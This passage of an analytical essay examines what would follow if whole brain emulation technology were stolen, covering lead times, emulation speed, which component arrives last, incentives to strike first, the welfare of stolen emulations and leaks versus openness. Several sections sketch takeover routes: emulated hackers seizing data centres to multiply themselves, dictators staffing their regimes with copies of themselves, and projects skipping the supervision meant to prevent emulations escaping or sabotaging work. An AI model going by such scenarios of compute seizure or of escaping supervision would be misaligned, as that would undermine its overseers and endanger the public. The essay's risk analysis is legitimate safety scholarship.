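For emulation, the crossover would come when emulated researchers did more to improve the technology than all the human researchers in the field. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation today, but running 500 emulated researchers would take ten million GPUs by Schons's estimate. The human field would probably also be much larger by then. So unless emulations were far cheaper than he expects, the crossover would come well after the first successful emulation. Until then, as KatjaGrace points out about Bostrom's argument, most of the improvement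 comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed.

In another of Bostrom's illustrations, people's work alone doubles a system's ability every 18 months. After the crossover, the system's own work adds to theirs, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Within about 18 months of the crossover, its ability has grown a thousandfold. If a rival reached the crossover six months later and grew in the same way, its ability would have grown less than fourfold by then. The six-month lead would make the leader about 260 times as capable as the rival.

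This model assumes that improvements keep getting easier as the system gets better. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that people who predict such explosive growth in AI have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. But Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a chance of about 60% that AI systems improving AI software would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. At that pace, a four-month lead would be worth over a year of progress at the old rate. Neither work is about emulations, which might be harder to redesign because researchers could copy a mind without fully understanding it.

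Even a large advantage in output does not guarantee victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of technology races includes a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. If one side's performance is ahead by g, its chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × g)). With g equal to 1, the leader has a 62% chance of winning if m is 0.5, but a 99% chance if m is 5. They expect m to be low when a technology requires a long search for an idea that works, because luck matters more, and high when the technology improves on something that already exists. A holder whose emulations were trying to invent a completely new weapon could therefore lose to a much weaker rival who happened to have the right idea.

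### Four years of monopoly or four centuries of thought?

Emulations might also think faster than people. An emulation running at 100 times human speed for 49 months would experience about 408 years. It would experience 267 years during the 2.7-year monopoly in the example, and 25 years even during the three months a thief would need to set up.

Running one person 100 times as fast would take at least 100 times as many processors, or two million by Schons's estimate, and the links between them would have to be fast enough to support that speed. The same machines could instead run 100 people at normal speed, who would also do a combined 408 years of thinking in 49 months.

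The fast person would do better at work where each step depends on the last, and the hundred would do better at work they could divide. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of a talk he gave with Shulman, similarly suggests that in AI research, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 working on the same thing for ten, because some insights take time and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Faster researchers could reach the insights sooner, but they would still have to wait for slow experiments to finish.

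To an emulated person running at 100 times human speed, a six-week experiment would seem to last 11 and a half years. A new drug would still need time to take effect in a patient, and a new chip factory would still take years to build. During the American nuclear monopoly, faster physicists might have improved the bomb's design, but the reactors would not have made plutonium any faster. The emulated people could work on something else while they waited, or their operators could pause them.

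Suppose a 49-month project is split evenly between thinking and physical work, with no overlap. If the thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the project still takes nearly 25 months. With the same speedup, a project that was originally 90% thinking takes a little over five months. In both cases, physical work takes up almost all the remaining time.

Running emulations faster than human speed would help research on making them cheaper more than most research, because much of that work consists of changing a program and checking whether the person still thinks normally. At 100 times human speed, the staff could find out in under four days whether a change caused problems after a year of experience. Making the neuron models more accurate might still require recordings from living brains, which would take as long as ever. The holder could improve the efficiency of its emulations quickly but would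 make slow progress on anything that required new biology or new factories.

Also, 408 years is far longer than anyone has stayed mentally fit. *The Age of Em* describes most emulations as near their peak productivity at a subjective age of 50 or more. If their abilities later declined, a project would have to keep starting again with younger copies and teaching them what their predecessors had learned.

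The theft would end the monopoly, but the holder would still be far ahead. If the thief could run the stolen people just as fast, both sides would gain the same amount of thinking time from then on. If the thief could run them only at normal speed, they would experience one year for every hundred that the holder's people did.

### The last technology to arrive

The number of rivals close behind the leader may depend on which technology was the last to be ready. In a talk on the economics of emulation, Hanson lists three requirements: computers, scans, and models of each type of brain cell. The first emulation becomes possible when the last of these is ready, and by then many groups may already have the other two.

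If affordable computing is the last requirement to be met, several groups may already have scans and software and be waiting for prices to fall. The group with the most money would be the first to run an emulation. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper every 4.8 years. A rival with half the leader's hardware budget could then afford an emulation about 17 months later, and one with a tenth of the budget would wait 4.8 years. An equally rich rival might succeed in the same month. A government could shorten any of these gaps by spending more. Theft would make little difference to rivals who already had their own scans and software, since they would lack only the money for a computer.

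A monopoly would also be least useful at first in this case, because the holder could run few copies and would have to wait for more computing power like everyone else. Sandberg notes that outsiders would also get plenty of warning, because researchers would already have emulated smaller animals.

If scanning is the last technology to arrive, rivals already know how to build the models and have cheap enough computers to run them, but they lack a good scan of a human brain. They can see what the holder has achieved and try to build similar microscopes, but in Sandberg's model, getting from serious scanning experiments to success takes about ten years on average. A rival who started late could be years behind, while one with nearly finished microscopes might need only months. In this case a single stolen scan could end the monopoly almost immediately, although in most other circumstances a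 scan would be the least useful thing to steal.

If cell models come last, there might be no close rivals. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines a similar case, in which people learn to model small units of the brain before anyone has built human-level AI. He suggests that this could lead to a sharp transition to a world dominated by uploads, as he then called emulations. Other groups might have had scans and computers for years without knowing how to use them, so they could catch up within weeks if someone leaked the equations for the cell models. Without a leak, the holder might keep its monopoly for much longer than in either of the other cases.

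Human-level AI might come long after cheap, powerful computers, because the software could take much longer to develop. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a popular argument that such computers would soon lead to human-level AI. In his summary of their talk, Sandberg calls the spare computing power that would build up before the software arrived a hardware overhang, and says that emulation could have one too. If neuroscience was the last thing emulation needed, the monopoly could therefore last unusually long, and its holder could have unusually powerful computers to exploit it.

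None of this makes it possible to predict which technology will be last, because a small change in method can change the results of Sandberg's model a lot. When he ran it with a different set of historical data on computer prices, the share of scenarios in which hardware came last fell from 56% to 32%, and the share for neuroscience rose from 35% to 51%.

Different groups might also solve different parts of the problem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working model as two largely independent problems. If one laboratory has excellent scans and another has the only accurate cell models, neither can emulate anyone. If the first laboratory steals the models, it gains a monopoly, but the second still has its models and needs only a good scan to end that monopoly.

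## Would theft make the world safer or more dangerous?

Theft could stop a company or government from using a monopoly on emulation to dominate everyone else. It could also give emulations to somebody worse, or start a fight between the thief and the victim.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which the necessary research happens, and on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if "economic property rights in CPU cycles" are essentially enforceable, meaning that whoever pays for a computer controls what it runs. If computing power is easy to steal, they think emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states.

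An emulation can work only while a computer is running it. A group can therefore have only as many emulated workers as it can buy or rent computers for, unless it can also break into other people's computers. Emulated hackers could do the breaking in, and each computer they took over would let the group run more hackers to break into others.

### Stealing a mind and stealing a computer

An owner is more likely to notice someone taking over a data centre than copying a saved emulation, because the takeover deprives the owner of the data centre.

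Stealing emulations and stealing computers to run them are each of limited use without the other. A gang that hijacked a data centre but had no emulations might use it to mine cryptocurrency instead. But the monopolist already has emulations, so it could use stolen computers to expand even if its own security was perfect.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, Eckersley explains why such a group could grow so quickly. A billionaire who leads badly will probably build an unsuccessful organisation, however much they spend. But copies of one person would share a goal and need less management, so 1,000 times the resources could mean 1,000 times the capacity.

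Suppose a group has ten emulated hackers, and each of them captures enough computing power every month to run one more copy. The group doubles monthly and has 1,280 members after seven months and about 41,000 after a year. But at Schons's estimate of 20,000 GPUs per emulation, 1,280 members would need over 25 million GPUs, or about 50 data centres with half a million GPUs each. The data centres' owners would notice long before the group reached that size. The hackers couldn't use millions of home computers instead, because an emulation needs fast links between its processors.

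If one emulation fitted on a single server, 41,000 members would need only 41,000 servers, which they could steal a few at a time from thousands of owners. Stealing computing power is therefore much more dangerous when each emulation needs little hardware.

### Why slower computers would help

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) also recommends doing the research as soon as possible, so that limited computing power acts as a natural barrier once somebody has uploaded a human brain.

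*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors or their equivalent. It would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at up to five times human speed. At top speed, each hour the person experiences would cost $4,000 to $16,000. Few employers would pay that, and a thief would have to hijack a large data centre to run one person.

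If computing became ten times cheaper every 4.8 years, the cost would fall to between $40 and $160 in just under ten years. During that time, governments could watch a few expensive emulations at work, pass laws about them and improve computer security. If the first emulation arrived ten years later, it would be cheap from the start, and governments would not have that time to prepare.

The argument depends on computers continuing to improve. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that Moore's law, the long trend towards more powerful chips, might end before neuroscientists understood enough to run an emulation. If so, waiting would not make the first emulations run faster. Hurrying also leaves less time to prepare before the first emulation, though people might make better use of the years afterwards, because they would know what they were preparing for.

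Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more emulations at the start. The benefit is presumably variety. If a thousand people's scans are already in storage when neuroscientists learn enough to run them, a thousand different people could soon be running. If scanning comes last, the first project might fill its computers with copies of the only person it has scanned.

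But the two recommendations conflict, because computers get faster while the scans are stored until the neuroscience is ready. The stored scans would also be exposed to theft for years. Anyone who later obtained the software could run emulations of people who had agreed to work for somebody else, or had not agreed to work at all.

### Theft as a check on power

Theft could make the world safer by preventing one group from keeping a monopoly. Some of the atomic spies were moved by this argument, because they did not want one country alone to have the bomb. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* accepts a similar argument about AI, that when several developers are close in progress, one of them is less likely to become powerful enough to keep all the benefits.

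However, a thief can end a monopoly and still be too weak to restrain the leader. If the work that emulations can do doubles every three months, a thief who is a year behind can do only a sixteenth as much. A country with a few nuclear bombs can deter one with hundreds, because each bomb could destroy a city. Emulated workers are not a deterrent in themselves, so the thief's emulations would have to develop a weapon, or good enough defences against the leader's weapons.

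The leader must also know about the theft. If it believes it still has a monopoly, it will act as if it does, and the thief has good reasons to keep the theft secret. The Soviet Union hoped to hide its first nuclear test, even though a secret bomb could not deter anyone.

Theft also gives the technology to whoever is best at stealing, which could be a terrible government with a good intelligence service. Among other risks, Eckersley lists the possibility that people with dangerous personality traits, such as sociopaths, could gain power through emulation. A dictator today needs officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. With stolen emulation software, he could fill their posts with copies of himself. *Uploading Brain into Computer* calls for a thorough process to choose the first person to be uploaded, who should be of a suitable age and have no brain injury or mental disorder, but a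 thief could ignore these requirements.

A theft could make the world safer if the original holder was worse than the thief, and being first to emulate a brain is no evidence of good character. But each additional group that obtained emulations would add to the risk, even if most were responsible. Bostrom worries that some future technology will make attack much easier than defence, and gives the example of a microbe that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. The more independent groups can develop such a technology, the more likely it is that one of them will use it.

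### Reasons to strike first

Eckersley warned that if groups of emulations had reason to fear one another, each might have an incentive to attack first, and the fighting could escalate unexpectedly. Theft could create this situation by turning one group into two.

A simple calculation shows how little fear it might take. Count victory as 1, defeat as 0 and peace as v. Let f be a group's chance of winning if it attacks first, s its chance if the rival does, and p the chance that the rival will attack if the group waits. Waiting is then worth (1 − p) × v + p × s, so attacking is better when

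p > (v − f) ÷ (v − s).

Suppose peace is worth 0.9, and the first attacker has an 80% chance of winning. The group should attack if it thinks there is more than a 14% chance that its rival will. If attacking first gives only a 60% chance of winning, the threshold rises to 60%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm the war would do to everyone else. It also leaves out that the rival is making the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to fear the other.

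If poor security makes computers easy to capture, the first attacker can delete the other side's emulations and run its own on the same machines, which gives it a large advantage. The victims could survive as hidden backups, but they would need new computers before they could fight back. *The Age of Em* predicts that in a mature economy of emulations, poverty would make war more likely and the emulations' greater age would make it less likely. Neither effect would do much to reduce the risk of conflict between two new projects that had just discovered each other.

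A monopoly holder that expects a theft may also act before it happens, as advocates of preventive war wanted the United States to do in the 1940s. If it expects to lose its monopoly within two or three years, it has to decide quickly whether to use it, whereas a holder that expects to keep it for 26 years has time to wait and negotiate.

Even a holder with no plans for war might cut corners on safety. Shulman (2012) points out that a business or state that delayed to develop more trustworthy emulations would risk losing an enormous competitive advantage. If it used untrustworthy ones in the meantime, people would have to supervise them to prevent escape or sabotage, which would slow the work. Bostrom describes the same problem in AI. If making a system safe takes six months of extra work, or makes it run a hundred times slower, a developer in a close race may skip the precautions. An emulation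 project with no close competitor would usually have time for them, but not if it expected someone to steal its files next month.

The fear of theft can do harm even if nobody steals anything, whereas theft can restrain a leader only if it succeeds and the leader finds out. So theft seems more dangerous than protective in most cases. The main exception is a leader that is already preparing to use its monopoly to seize power, since a theft can hardly make its intentions worse. Outsiders may not recognise such a leader in time.

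### What happens to the stolen person

A stolen emulation may be a kidnapped person as well as an asset. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to an emulation's computer could erase or alter its mind, and that emulations could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying".

Chomanski starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. You are vulnerable to somebody if you lack something you need to flourish, only they can provide it, and they are free to withhold it. An emulation in a thief's data centre depends on the thief for everything, even to keep thinking. The thief could torture it, put it to work or delete it without anyone else knowing.

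A thief could hold an emulated person captive for longer than a human lifetime, because a file doesn't age, and could copy the file to make more prisoners. The cost of computing would limit this at first. At $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, running one person for a year would cost between $175 million and $700 million, which few people would spend out of cruelty. At a dollar an hour, someone could hold a thousand copies captive for a year for less than $9 million. A period of slow, expensive computing would therefore help protect people whose scans were stolen, as well as making emulation less disruptive.

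It is uncertain who the victim of a theft would be. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that an emulation might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would not necessarily be the person whose brain was scanned. If it isn't conscious, it can't suffer, but the thief could still search its memories for the secrets of the original person and their family and friends. If it is conscious but a different person, the original's consent to the scan does little to justify what is done to the emulation, because the emulation never agreed to anything.

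A stolen emulation might not have had a much better life with its lawful holder. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to Hanson on Econlib (2016), predicts that most emulations will be "effectively slaves" because most people, and therefore the law, won't regard them as human. He also expects people at first to control whose brains they copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake up. If he is right, a theft would often transfer an already enslaved emulation to a new owner.

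In *The Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that emulations could be enslaved but argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning them. That might be true once thousands of emulations were competing for every job. During a monopoly, few would be for hire, so a skilled one could earn far more than the cost of its computer. The profit from forcing a stolen emulation of an engineer to work could therefore be greatest in the early years, when theft would also do the most to end the monopoly.

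Chomanski thinks competition would protect emulations better than a single authority. Emulations could pay security companies to protect them and switch if the service was bad, or choose among countries that wanted their taxes. This is an argument against letting one monopolist control them all. But a stolen emulation can't choose a new protector, because the thief controls its money and messages. Theft therefore lets more people run an emulation without giving it more protectors to choose from.

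Stolen emulations would need outside help. Chomanski suggests that security companies might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use, and that people could hire protection for their emulations before being scanned. Such a contract could cover a search for stolen copies. The search might work against a criminal gang, but a foreign intelligence service could hide one emulation in a data centre that already used a lot of electricity.

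### Is a leak the same as openness?

If theft is likely, a project might consider giving the technology away. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Because there are some arguments that security is achievable, they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

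Bostrom's paper helps to explain why security matters so much. If everyone has the same AI code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Computing power is fairly widely distributed, people can buy it, and governments can partly control it. Influence would then roughly follow existing wealth and power, instead of going to whichever small group made a breakthrough. Whether that is an improvement is debatable, but it would make a sudden takeover by a small group less likely. With emulation, this holds only while owners keep control of their computers. If they lose it, publishing the software would let any good hacker run an army of emulations on other people's machines.

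Most AI companies are far from being able to prevent theft by the most capable states. In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum discussion at the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, one reader suggests that if highly capable AI arrives before emulation, it might be able to hack or enslave an emulated person relatively easily. Such AI could also help defenders, and computer security may be very different by the time anyone emulates a human. Eckersley and Sandberg's condition could still be met, but today it is a weak basis for publishing everything.

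A leak has many of the drawbacks of deliberate openness and few of its benefits. Both narrow the gap between competitors, which makes it harder for the leader to pause. But a developer can choose what to share, while a thief takes whatever is most useful, probably starting with the code. Bostrom favours openness about safety methods and goals, but is much more doubtful about releasing source code when advanced AI is near. Outside experts who find a flaw in published software can report it, whereas a thief may keep it secret and use it in another break-in.

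Deliberate sharing can also assure developers that they will get some of the benefits even if they lose the race, which gives them less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. A leak gives them no assurance about the next version, and it will probably make the victim more secretive. A thief who keeps the files private adds a second secretive project.

Bostrom's distinction applies well to emulation software but poorly to the emulations themselves. A company can publish a model's weights without obviously wronging anyone, but publishing a saved emulation would let anyone with a large enough computer run and torture that person. *The Age of Em* predicts that some emulations will let anyone copy and run them. But a volunteer could never withdraw that permission, and every future copy would be bound by it. *Uploading Brain into Computer* raises the similar question of whether an emulation must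 fulfil a contract it had no part in signing.

Openness would therefore have to apply to the software but not to scans of people. Open software might still protect people, because someone who could legally download it and scan a willing volunteer would have less reason to steal a stranger's scan. The remaining thieves would want scans of particular people, for their skills or secrets.

Openness and leaks would both make it harder to limit the number of emulations. Copying could then push emulated workers' earnings down to the cost of running them, and Bostrom worries that their lives might be miserable. A country that passed laws to protect them could lose emulation businesses to countries that didn't. A monopolist could choose to make fewer copies, but the profit from copying would give it little reason to. Once many groups had the software, nearly every government would have to cooperate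 to limit copying, and *The Age of Em* adds that this would take strong surveillance.

Timing may matter more than the choice between open and closed. Bostrom notes that openness has few drawbacks while advanced AI is still far off, because most of what developers publish early will have spread anyway by the time it matters. The same is probably true of today's fly connectomes and neuron models. A project could share these and stop publishing when it got close to emulating a human. But if rivals knew it planned to stop, its early openness would not convince them that it would share the final result, and they would still have a reason to steal it.
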